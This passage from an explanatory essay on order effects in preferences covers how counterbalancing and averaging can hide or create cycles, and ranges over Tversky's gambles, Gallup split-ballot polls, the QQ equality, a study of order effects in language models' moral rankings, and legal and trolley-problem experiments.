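So far, Marta has made a definite choice after each history. If her choices vary even after the same history, the limits depend on how they vary. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, works this out for mixtures of different people, and the mathematics is the same for mixtures of histories. If how often each person picks the better item depends only on where the two items stand on a single scale of value, the same limits hold for mixtures of such people with up to six items. But some pairs may be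 harder to compare for reasons unrelated to value. After one history, Marta might always pick A over B and B over C, but find A and C so hard to compare that she picks at random. Her total is then 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, although none of her majority choices contradicts the ranking A-B-C. Si shows that with such pairs the limits for three items widen from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 2.5.

### When each pair has its own histories

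The limit of 2 also assumes that all the pairs share one mixture. The warm-ups ensured this because they were drawn independently of the pair that followed. A design that shuffles only the items under study may not ensure it.

Suppose that a computer shuffles A, B and C, shows Marta the first proposal alone, and then asks her to choose between the other two. Each proposal comes first equally often, so the design looks balanced. But Marta always compares A with B after reading C, B with C after reading A, and C with A after reading B. If she judges each pair by the worst fault of the proposal she has just read, the result is:

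| Read first | Its worst fault | Marta's ranking | Pair on offer | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | cost | A-B-C | A or B | A |
| A | reach | B-C-A | B or C | B |
| B | durability | C-A-B | C or A | C |

Every step of the cycle now holds with certainty, and the total is 3. Marta has the same three rankings as with the warm-ups, but the average for each pair now includes only one of them, so the three averages never describe the same state of mind.

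A researcher who tested these data against the triangle inequality would conclude that no mixture of rankings could have produced them, and might call Marta irrational. To discover that she ranks the proposals coherently after reading C, the researcher would have to ask her about all three pairs at that point, including A against C. The researcher can't ask this under the current design, because Marta never gets to choose a proposal she has already read.

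The cycle can be weaker than this. Suppose that in some sessions Marta reads nothing before she sees the pair, and in those sessions she ranks the proposals A-B-C. She still always picks A over B and B over C, but she picks C over A only in sessions where she has read B. If 40% of the sessions for each pair have no history, the shares are 100%, 100% and 60%, which form a cycle and add up to 2.6. If 80% have no history, the last share falls to 20% and the cycle disappears, but the total of 2.2 still breaks the triangle inequality. Pair-specific histories can therefore have a detectable effect on the shares even when the majorities form a ranking.

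Small differences between the pairs' histories can't raise the total far above 2. Suppose each pair's mixture of histories differs from a common mixture in at most a share δ of the weight. Then each choice share differs by at most δ from its value under the common mixture, so the total is at most 2 + 3δ. If the choice after each history is definite, a total of 2.3 therefore requires at least one pair's mixture to differ from the common one in at least 0.1 of the weight.

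### Mean ratings

If each proposal gets a single average score, the scores can't form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Every order scheme therefore produces a ranking, possibly with ties. The same is true if the researcher reduces pair choices to one number per item, such as its average share of wins, which is the Borda count used in preference learning.

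A cycle can arise again when raters score the proposals in separate two-item sessions. Suppose every proposal scores 5, except that A scores 7 right after B, B scores 7 right after C, and C scores 7 right after A. Perhaps A solves a problem that readers notice in B, B solves one they notice in C, and C solves one they notice in A. In each session, half the raters see one order and half see the other.

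| Session | One order | The other order | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 5, then B 5 | B 5, then A 7 | A 6, B 5 |
| B and C | B 5, then C 5 | C 5, then B 7 | B 6, C 5 |
| C and A | C 5, then A 5 | A 5, then C 7 | C 6, A 5 |

In three perfectly counterbalanced experiments, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by one point. Fresh raters would give all three proposals a 5, and pooling the sessions would also produce a tie, at 5.5 each. The cycle persists even if the proposals aren't equally good, as long as the best and the worst differ by less than one point on first reading.

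Many kinds of carryover can't create such a cycle. Suppose that each item *x* adds a fixed amount c(*x*) to whatever follows it, and let g(*x*) be the score of *x* when read first. By the crossover formula τ − λ/2, A's mean in a balanced session exceeds B's by

[g(A) − c(A)/2] − [g(B) − c(B)/2].

Each item again has a single number, so the sessions can produce a wrong ranking but not a cycle. Contrast effects that only exaggerate the gap between two items can't create a cycle either, because the better item stays ahead. This holds even if the contrast is stronger for some pairs, as Radbruch and Schiprowski found for similar candidates. A cycle requires carryover that depends on the combination of items, such as when one proposal resolves a doubt that another raised.

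### The dispute over Tversky's gambles

Much of the testing of mixtures on real choices goes back to Tversky's (1969) claim, in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, that people's preferences can form cycles. He counted a person as preferring one option to another if they chose it more than half the time, and argued that inconsistency alone could not produce a cycle in such preferences.

Tversky designed five gambles to produce a cycle. The odds rose and the prize fell in small steps, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 in gamble a to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 in gamble e. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighboring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart. In a preliminary session, eight of 18 Harvard students chose in roughly this way. Those eight then compared each of the ten pairs 20 times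 over five weekly sessions. Six of them had cycles, and the violation of transitivity was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test.

Tversky's criterion treats a person's majority choices over many occasions as their preferences on each occasion. But as the case of Jim's advisor shows, preferences that are transitive on every occasion can produce majorities that form a cycle, which is Condorcet's paradox. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the same data against the triangle inequality. Tversky's first student chose a over c in 70% of trials, c over e in 60%, and e over a in 85%. These shares sum to 2.15, above the limit of 2, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for this student's violations (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students had shares outside the limits, but the excess was statistically significant for only one. Since Tversky had selected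 the students for their tendency toward cycles, this is weak evidence against a mixture of transitive preferences.

An interview afterward also supports Tversky's explanation. One student described choosing the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Someone who follows this rule has cyclic preferences at every moment, without any change in mood or history. The choice shares alone aren't enough to distinguish this student from one whose rankings vary.

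Regenwetter and colleagues ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices for every pair within each of three sets of five gambles. One set used Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, another used gambles with equal expected value, and the third offered prizes such as about 40 movie rentals. Two of the 54 data sets, both from the same student, violated the mixture model significantly. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce two or three. To check whether the test could detect violations, the researchers simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings can produce, and the test rejected 76.6% of them.

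The experiment comes close to giving each pair its own histories, because a pair never appeared if either of its gambles had been in the previous trial from the same set. To reduce memory effects, the researchers put choices from the other sets and a distractor between trials from the same set. The good fit suggests that any remaining pair-specific carryover was too small to push the shares detectably past the limits.

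Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's gambling task and report predictable majority cycles in many individual data sets. A mixture of rankings can produce majority cycles, so this doesn't contradict the result of Regenwetter and colleagues. But it means that a researcher who interprets each majority as a preference will often find a cycle.

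### What a passed test leaves open

When choice shares pass the test, a mixture of coherent rankings could have produced them, but so could incoherent judgments. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines a person who makes all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 the person makes the three opposite choices. The choices in every round form a cycle, but the three shares are each 66%, and their total of 1.98 passes the test.

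Birnbaum therefore recommends recording the combination of answers in each round, not only the share for each pair. He agrees that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weak, but objects to Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that a person's answers are statistically independent. In his own model, a person's true preferences stay fixed throughout a round, but the person sometimes makes random errors. He applies both models to invented data in which 71 of 200 rounds contain the same cycle. The shares satisfy the triangle inequality, but if the answers were independent, only about 55 rounds would be expected to contain that cycle. His model fits almost perfectly if the person's true preferences are cyclic in 66% of rounds and follow the ranking A-C-B in the rest.

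A circle within a round doesn't prove incoherence either. Suppose Marta gets a newly drawn warm-up before every question, with each warm-up equally likely. She will answer A over B, B over C and C over A in (2/3)³, or about 30%, of rounds, even though each answer follows a ranking. One student in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues produced 55 circles among 200 sets of three answers, and the student's choice shares still fit a mixture of rankings. To interpret a circle within a round, a researcher has to know whether the history stayed the same throughout the round.

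Passing the test also doesn't identify the mixture. If all three shares are 50%, the person may have ranked the items A-B-C half the time and C-B-A the other half, or B-C-A half the time and A-C-B the other half. For three items, the mixture is unique when the total is at either limit. When the total is exactly 2, for example, the only possible rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the shares determine their weights. Even then, we can't tell from the shares which histories led to which ranking.

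In pooled data, the mixture may be over people instead of histories. Si reanalyzed an experiment in which 31 people each chose once from each of the 136 possible pairs of 17 snacks. The group preferred M&M's to Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks to Reese's, and Reese's to M&M's, with 58.1% choosing the preferred snack in each pair. These three proportions sum to 1.74, which is within the limits. Cycles appeared in 4% of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, but every set of three, four or five snacks fit some mixture of rankings.

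A separate task gives direct evidence of where the variation came from. The same people said ten times whether they would prefer each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Nine always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six always had the opposite order. The 58.1% cycle is therefore probably the ordinary Condorcet paradox among people with stable tastes. With only the pooled shares, a researcher could not rule out that the 31 people were identical and their tastes changed with what they had just seen.

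Si's other data set is much larger, with 192,000 judgments about which of two distorted images looks more like an original, 40 for each of 4,800 comparisons. The majorities were inconsistent with any single ranking in 7.3% of the sets of five images, while the shares were inconsistent with any mixture of rankings in 0.7%. The mixture model fit more often even though it allows fewer combinations of shares. For five items, only 4.8% of all possible combinations fit a mixture, compared with 11.7% that fit a single ranking with majorities of any size.

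### Averaging can create a fit

Averaging over presentation orders before testing for cycles can hide them. Suppose a judge's choices always form a cycle when the options appear in one order, and the reverse cycle when they appear in the other. Averaging the two orders gives 50% for every pair, which fits a mixture of rankings even though the judge never followed a ranking.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something similar in five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the models to pick the worse of two short descriptions of wrongdoing. Each described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. The 21 pairs came at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 altogether. The researchers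 ran the models without step-by-step reasoning and read the probability of each answer directly, rather than estimating choice shares from repeated questions.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fit a single ranking of the principles, but only eight of those sets had a probability of at least 90% for every pair. In 13 sets, the probabilities fit a mixture of rankings, meaning that the researchers' computer search found weights on the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven principles that reproduced all 21 probabilities. These pass rates are not comparable with those for Tversky's gambles, because the test on people allows for sampling error and the test on exact probabilities allows almost no error.

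Switching only the order of the two descriptions in each pair changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care fell from the worst wrong to the second-least serious.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. The averages for four of the five models now fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and the four rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. None of Gemini's 12 sets had fit a mixture, but their average did. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the four models share a stable moral hierarchy.

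The linear ordering polytope is convex, so the average of points inside it is always inside. The average of points outside it may also fall inside. Averaging can therefore produce a fit to a mixture where there was none, but it can't remove a fit that every point already had.

A fit to a single ranking can appear or disappear. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of choices among *x*, *y* and *z*:

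| Choices | *x* over *y* | *y* over *z* | *z* over *x* | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 90% | 60% | 10% | *x*-*y*-*z* |
| The other set | 20% | 90% | 100% | *y*-*z*-*x* |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 55% | cycle |

If the two sets come from the two presentation orders, ordinary counterbalancing turns two rankings into a cycle. Two histories are enough here because the choices are probabilistic. If the choices were definite, at least three histories would be needed, because with only two, the one with more weight would decide every disagreement. Testing each presentation order separately would reveal both rankings.

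## Surveys: opinion polls that ask two questions in both orders

In a *split-ballot* poll, the polling company divides its sample at random and gives each half a different version of the questionnaire. If the versions differ only in the order of two questions, A and B, the history before each answer is known. Answers from the half asked A first estimate f(A, ∅) and f(B, A), and answers from the half asked B first estimate f(B, ∅) and f(A, B), where f is now the share of people who say yes.

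Question order can change answers a great deal. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) cites a 1950 study in which 36% of people accepted communist reporters when that question came first, and 73% when it came second. In *Why Question Order Changes Poll Results*, Frankovic gives an example from CBS News, whose surveys she directed. In January 1995, 20% of respondents had a favorable opinion of Senator Bob Dole when the question followed several about Bill Clinton. In February, 40% did when the identically worded question followed one about Pat Buchanan, whom only 10% viewed favorably. Frankovic attributes the jump to contrast with Buchanan, but two polls taken a month apart are weaker evidence than a split ballot.

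She advises rotating the order of the names, as CBS News does for presidential candidates, and calls this the safest way to minimize order effects. A rotated rating is an average over the other names on the list. If half the respondents had heard about Clinton just before Dole and half had heard about Buchanan, Dole's rating would have been about 30%. Replacing Buchanan with someone more popular would probably have lowered it, even if nobody's opinion of Dole had changed.

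### Four Gallup polls

On September 6–7, 1997, Gallup asked half of a sample of 1,002 people whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then the same question about his vice president, Al Gore. The other half heard the questions in the opposite order. Moore (2002) reviewed this poll and three similar ones, each showing a different pattern. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) tabulates every combination of answers. The percentages below cover only respondents who answered yes or no, whereas Gallup's published figures include everyone.

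| Pair | Yes when first | Yes when second | Gap when first | Gap when second | Gap after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | 53.5%, 76.2% | 58.8%, 66.7% | 22.7 | 7.9 | 15.3 |
| Rose, Jackson | 66.2%, 48.3% | 53.9%, 35.6% | 17.9 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Gingrich, Dole | 47.6%, 68.7% | 40.9%, 71.4% | 21.1 | 30.5 | 25.8 |
| White hostility, black hostility | 41.6%, 46.1% | 53.9%, 56.0% | 4.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

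Gore leads Clinton by 22.7 points among respondents asked about each man first, and by 7.9 points among those asked about each man second. Averaging the two gives a lead of about 15 points, which matches neither context. Clinton's 5.3-point rise from first to second position could be chance in a sample of this size, but by a simple test the 14.8-point narrowing of the gap is too large to be chance. As with the concert hall and the budgeted plan, the right figure to report depends on whether first answers or comparative ones matter more.

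In July 1999 Gallup asked whether two baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Support for each player was more than 12 points lower when he was asked about second. The two drops were nearly equal, which is the condition for order effects to cancel, so the gap between the players stays near 18 points and averaging the two orders recovers it. But average support, 60.1% for Rose and 41.9% for Jackson, is about 6 points below each player's support when he was asked about first. A newspaper using the first answers could report that nearly half the public would admit Jackson, while one using the average could report that a clear majority would not.

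Rotation was still useful in this poll. Rose led Jackson by 30.6 points (66.2% to 35.6%) among people who heard about Rose first, but by only 5.6 points among people who heard about Jackson first. Using a single fixed order would have produced a badly wrong estimate of the difference. For Clinton and Gore, the leads in the two orders were 13.2 and 17.4 points, so rotation made much less difference.

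One of the other two polls shows a contrast, and the other shows a joint increase. In a 1995 poll on the honesty of the Republican leaders Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, being asked about second lowered Gingrich's rating and slightly raised Dole's, so the gap between them widened. In 1996 Gallup asked how many white people dislike black people, and how many black people dislike white people. For each question, the share answering "many" or "almost all" was about 10 to 12 points higher when it was asked second. Averaging the two orders almost preserves the small gap between the questions, but puts both shares 5 or 6 points above their levels when asked first.

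Ho and Min's check, which compares the first-position gap with the second-position gap, amounts in a split ballot to counting the yeses in each half. Write C₁ and G₁ for the shares who say yes to Clinton and Gore when each comes first, and C₂ and G₂ for the shares when each comes second. The two gaps are equal if

G₁ − C₁ = G₂ − C₂, or equivalently G₁ + C₂ = C₁ + G₂.

The left side of the second equation is the average number of yeses per person in the Gore-first half, 1.35, and the right side is the same average in the Clinton-first half, 1.20. The two differ, so the gap depends on position. For Rose and Jackson, both halves average 1.02.

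### The QQ equality

The Clinton and Gore data have a regularity that the separate ratings hide. The tabulated shares correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 219 | 243 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 20 | 11 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 79 | 86 |
| No to both | 129 | 92 |
| Total | 447 | 432 |

The order hardly affected how many people gave different answers about Clinton and Gore. In the Clinton-first half, 22.1% did (99 of 447), compared with 22.5% in the Gore-first half (97 of 432). The main difference was that more people trusted both men when Gore came first (56% instead of 49%) and fewer trusted neither (21% instead of 29%).

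Wang and Busemeyer call this pattern the *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question". For any two yes-or-no questions A and B, it requires that

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes).

Probability theory alone doesn't require the equality to hold, since different people answered in each order. Wang and Busemeyer derived it from the mathematics physicists use for measurements whose order matters. They don't claim that the brain works by quantum physics.

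In the simplest version of the model, a person's belief is an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface. Each question has two perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no. The chance of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the yes axis, and giving an answer moves the arrow onto that answer's axis. In the worked example, the arrow starts where Clinton would get a yes 70% of the time if asked about first, and Gore 96%. The two sets of axes are 45 degrees apart, so after the first answer the arrow lies halfway between the other question's yes and no axes. Each man therefore gets a yes half the time when asked about second, whereas Gore leads by 26 points when each is asked about first.

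The equality holds because the chance that the second answer differs from the first depends only on the angle between the two sets of axes, which is the same whichever question comes first. Wang and Busemeyer prove that the equality also holds in spaces with more dimensions, where an answer can correspond to a plane or something larger instead of a single axis.

A year later, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on national surveys. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* reports strong support for it in studies with 651 to 3,006 participants each. According to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), the 70 surveys were the four Gallup polls and 66 from the Pew Research Center, and the equality held whenever two questions came back to back.

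A survey in which order makes no difference satisfies the equality automatically, so counting successes overstates the evidence. A better test is whether the changes offset each other when order does matter. In the Gore-first half, the share trusting only Clinton was 1.9 points lower than in the Clinton-first half, and the share trusting only Gore was 2.2 points higher. If the equality were exact, the two changes would be equal and opposite in every survey. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) plot these pairs of changes for all 70 surveys and find a correlation of −0.82. In a single poll with about 440 people in each half, sampling error in the difference is typically around 3 points, so the match to within 0.3 points for Clinton and Gore was partly luck.

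The Rose and Jackson poll clearly fails the test. When asked about Rose first, 34.2% of people gave different answers for the two players, compared with 19.0% when asked about Jackson first. Wang and Busemeyer argue that their model predicts this failure, because it assumes that only answering the first question changes a person's belief before the second. In this poll, the interviewers introduced each player by explaining that Rose was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on games, and Jackson because of charges that he took money to help fix the 1919 World Series. People who were asked about Jackson second had therefore also learned something new since their first answer.

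*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could count as part of each question. That would leave two longer questions with nothing between them, and the equality should hold. The objection has some merit, because the wording of a poll question often contains information, and the model needs a principled rule for when that information counts as a separate event.

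A pollster can't use the QQ equality to judge whether rotation is safe. The equality depends on how many people answer the two questions differently, while recovering the first-answer gap depends on how many people in each half say yes. Averaging misses the first-answer gap by 7 points for Clinton and Gore, who satisfy the equality, but recovers it almost exactly for Rose and Jackson, who violate it.

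### Other explanations of the equality

The simplest quantum model, which represents each answer as a single axis, can't account for the Clinton and Gore poll. It predicts that people who say yes to the first question will switch answers on the second as often as people who say no. But 8% of the 239 people who first said they trusted Clinton then said no to Gore, while 38% of the 208 who first said they distrusted Clinton then said yes to Gore. In *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015) derived a stricter test from the same symmetry and found that single-axis models fail it on most of the available data sets. The test doesn't apply to models that use more than one axis per answer, but they argue that these models need tests of their own.

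The equality also has a much plainer possible source. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, considers people who, with probability *r*, repeat their first answer to the second question, and otherwise answer as if the second question had come first. If *a* and *b* are the shares who say yes to A and B when each comes first, the chance of two different answers is

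(1 − *r*)[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*].

Exchanging *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly without any quantum mathematics. Kang also proves that a mixture of groups satisfies the equality if each group does and the groups have the same weights in both orders, which random assignment ensures apart from chance differences. A population of Democrats and Republicans with different opinions and different habits of repetition could therefore satisfy it.

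But repetition can't fully explain the polls. If everyone has the same repetition rate, the second rating always moves toward the first, and the two questions move by equal amounts in opposite directions. A rate of one third would raise Clinton's rating and lower Gore's by 7.6 points each, roughly matching the actual changes of 5.3 and 9.5. But a shared rate can't explain why the gap between Gingrich and Dole widened, or why both answers about racial hostility rose. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues had already tested a repetition model that satisfies the equality. The model predicts that order effects are proportional to the gap between the two questions, but the correlation across the surveys was only 0.04. Busemeyer and Wang add that traditional models of anchoring and adjustment fail on the same surveys.

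Researchers also disagree about what happens when an interviewer returns to the first question. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) argues that for many questions people will repeat their earlier answer, even after a different question in between. The standard quantum model can't produce both this repetition and an order effect, because answering about Gore should make the answer about Clinton uncertain again. Busemeyer, a coauthor of that criticism, later tested the prediction with 325 participants and 12 sets of issues. *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) reports results that favor the quantum account.

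*Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) describes models that produce order effects and satisfy the equality even though the two questions are compatible in the quantum sense, so a person can hold definite answers to both at once. These models differ from the original one in how answering changes the person's state. The equality therefore constrains theories of order effects, but satisfying it doesn't show that people lack settled opinions.

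### Is there an answer underneath?

Wang and Busemeyer believe that people often lack a settled pair of answers before they are asked. In *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (2015), they argue that a person may be unable to hold a definite position on Clinton and on Gore at the same time, and that asking a question helps to create the answer. On this view, a person's starting belief fixes the chance of a yes to whichever question comes first. But it doesn't contain a pair of answers that both orders measure with some error, so averaging the orders can't recover such a pair. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* concludes more generally that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away".

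In Wang and Busemeyer's account, people who have often considered two questions together may come to represent them jointly, and the order then stops mattering. They cite field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 presidential campaigns, in which order effects on opinions about issues shrank as the election approached. This fits their account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people had made up their minds by then.

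*Context-Content Systems of Random Variables* (Dzhafarov and Kujala, 2015) presents *Contextuality-by-Default* as a framework for describing data, one that no experiment could refute. A random variable is a quantity whose value varies by chance, such as a randomly chosen respondent's answer. Here, "Clinton, heard first" and "Clinton, heard second" are two different random variables that share a question. Different people give the two answers, so the probability that someone says yes in both positions is undefined, rather than zero.

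Dzhafarov and Kon (2017), in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, use this labeling to argue that ordinary probability can handle order effects. Saying yes to A at time 1 and to B at time 2 is a different event from saying yes to B at time 1 and to A at time 2. Their example is the question "Is this the first question I am asking?" Everyone should say yes when it comes first and no when it comes second. A pollster who rotated the order would find 50% agreement, but nobody would take that figure for the public's underlying view.

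The next step in the framework is to check whether the answers to the two versions of a question differ more than their separate percentages require. Suppose the same people could answer in both orders without remembering the other occasion. Given Clinton's 53.5% and 58.8%, at most 94.7% of them could give the same answer about him both times. For Gore, the limit is 90.5%. The data are *noncontextual* if one imaginary population could reach both limits and still reproduce the pairs of answers in each half of the poll. Kang shows that this is possible exactly when the share of people who answer the two questions differently changes between orders by no more than the sum of the two order effects.

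The comparison for Clinton and Gore is 0.3 against 14.8 points. The Rose and Jackson data also pass the test, with 15.1 against 25.0 points, even though they violate the QQ equality. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015) found no contextuality in opinion polls or in several other kinds of behavioral data. In *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018) later designed crowdsourced choices that did fail the test. They conclude that explaining the polls need only involve assuming that each answer depends on its own question and that the first question also influences the second answer.

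Passing the test is equally compatible with a stable opinion that the earlier question sometimes disturbs and with two answers that people construct on the spot, neither more basic than the other. Contextuality-by-Default doesn't distinguish between these accounts, so it gives no reason to treat the average of the two variables as a third variable unaffected by earlier questions. Under both accounts, 56.1% is how often people call Clinton honest when half of them have just judged Gore, but neither implies that the same share would call him honest regardless of what they were asked before.

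### One order per person

Gallup observed each respondent in only one order, so the polls estimate the population averages f(Clinton, ∅) and f(Clinton, Gore) but not both values for any one person. The rise from 53.5% to 58.8% means that at least 5.3% of people would answer differently depending on the order. The figure could be as high as 87.7%, if 46.5% would switch from no to yes when Gore came first and 41.2% from yes to no. The same calculation for Gore gives a range of 9.5% to 57.2%.

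This range is consistent with very different populations. At least 85% of people might have opinions of both men that don't depend on the order, while a small minority is easily swayed. Or most people's opinion of Clinton might depend on whether they have just judged Gore, with the changes largely canceling out in the total. A larger sample would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which case is true.

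Asking the same people again only partly helps. Someone who has answered about Clinton and then Gore can answer about Clinton again, as participants did in Busemeyer and Wang's experiment. But by then the person has heard both questions and may repeat their first answer from memory, so the second answer doesn't show what they would have said about Clinton after hearing only about Gore.

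## Experiments: moral and legal cases judged in both orders

Order effects also appear when people decide life-or-death cases and have to explain their decisions. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants, most of them laypeople. In the basic design, each person decides two similar cases in random order. Most people approve of one case and disapprove of the other when they judge each alone.

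### Two patients who want to donate their organs

In Study 1, 199 people acted as judges in two versions of a case. In both, a hospital patient wants to die and donate his organs to two people who will otherwise die soon. Suicide is legal in England and Wales but assisting it is not, so the patient and the hospital ask the court whether he may kill himself on hospital premises. The patient has multiple sclerosis (MS) in one version and long-term depression in the other, and the texts are otherwise essentially identical. Participants granted or refused the application, rated its acceptability from 0 to 100 and gave their reasons. They had to answer the first case before completing the second.

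| Case | Mean when judged first | Mean when judged second | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS | 57.9 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| Depression | 32.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Gap | 25.1 | 16.2 | 20.7 |

Troop and Lagnado call the depression case *stable* because its rating hardly depended on its position, and the MS case *labile* because its rating did depend on position. Chance could easily explain the drop of 5.6 points for depression, but not the drop of 14.5 points for MS (p = 0.003). Even in the stable case, the share of people granting the application fell from 21% to 9%, a statistically significant drop.

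The counterbalanced average for the MS case is 50.7, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and 100 of the 199 participants granted the application. The split is close to even only when the two orders are combined. Of the participants who read the MS case first, 62% granted the application, compared with only 39% of those who had just decided the depression case.

On average, people rated the MS application 20.7 points higher than the depression application, but how much the illness mattered to them depended heavily on which case they read first. The gap was 10.6 points (43.4 against 32.8) among people who read the depression case first and 30.7 points (57.9 against 27.2) among those who read the MS case first.

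### A judgment that moves away from the one before

Study 2 used a shipwreck scenario based on an English murder case from 1884. Three starving sailors are adrift in a lifeboat. In the apprentice case, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice and do so while he sleeps. In the captain case, all three draw lots, and the captain loses and lets the others kill him. In both cases, the survivors eat the body. Participants acted as jurors and rated from 0 to 100 how reasonable it was for the accused to argue that circumstances forced them to kill.

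The captain case was stable, with a rating of 69.3 when judged first and 64.4 when judged second. The apprentice case was labile, and its rating fell from 51.5 when judged first to 36.2 when judged second. Jurors were harsher on the apprentice killing after judging the fairer captain killing, so the labile rating moved away from that of the preceding case. In Study 1 it had moved toward the preceding case's rating, as in the earlier experiments on moral dilemmas that Troop and Lagnado review.

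This affects whether the counterbalanced gap underestimates or overestimates the gap between first impressions. In Study 1 it is about 4 points too small. In Study 2 it is 23.0 points, about 5 points larger than the first-impression gap of 17.8. With roughly 100 people in each order, chance could account for either discrepancy, but judgments of the labile cases clearly changed with order.

All four cases in the two studies got lower ratings in second position, possibly because participants become stricter as they go on. A design with two items in two orders can't separate such a position effect from carryover that differs between the items, as Koner explained for crossover trials. A general 5-point drop would explain the change in the stable cases and about a third of the change in the labile ones, leaving around 10 points unexplained.

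Study 3 replicated the result with a new sample of 300. The conviction rate was 71% among jurors who saw only the apprentice case and 92% among those who had judged the captain case first. No group judged the apprentice case after an unrelated one, so any earlier case might have had some effect.

### Transfer between trolley cases

The design of these legal experiments comes from research on the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the person.

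Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, asked 50 participants about Switch, Push and three intermediate versions, with three lives at stake instead of five. Half went from Switch to Push, and the others went in reverse. Everyone rated from 1 to 6 whether the person in the story should act, and a computer kept them from changing earlier answers. Another 100 students had served as fresh raters, each rating a single version.

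| Version | Fresh raters | Switch first | Push first | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 | 3.38 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 | 3.18 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 | 3.18 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

The scale's midpoint is 3.5. On average, fresh raters and people who begin with Switch approve of three of the five actions, while people who begin with Push reject all five. The average of the two orders is also below the midpoint for all five, so a researcher who published only that average (the last column) would conclude that people oppose diverting the trolley. The sample is too small to establish that the true average for Switch is below 3.5, but it is well below the fresh raters' 4.45.

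Only disapproval carried over from one case to the next. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three came to approve of an action by the end of the sequence. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 had come to disapprove by the time they reached Push. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who rejects Push may settle on a rule such as "don't kill an innocent person", which also rules out the action in every later case. Alternatively, Push may provoke a strong emotion that makes people's judgment of it hard to change and influences their judgments of later cases.

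The small steps between versions probably strengthened the effect. In an earlier experiment that Wiegmann and colleagues review, participants judged only Switch and Push, and acceptance of Switch fell only from 94% to 78% when Push came first.

### Professional philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups on several kinds of moral dilemma and found order effects of about the same size in all three. If the effects came from unfamiliarity with the cases, the philosophers should have been less prone to them. According to *Instability of philosophers' judgments* (2011), a summary of the results, 54% of philosophers rated a Push case and a Switch case as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. For academics in other fields, the figures were 55% and 71%.

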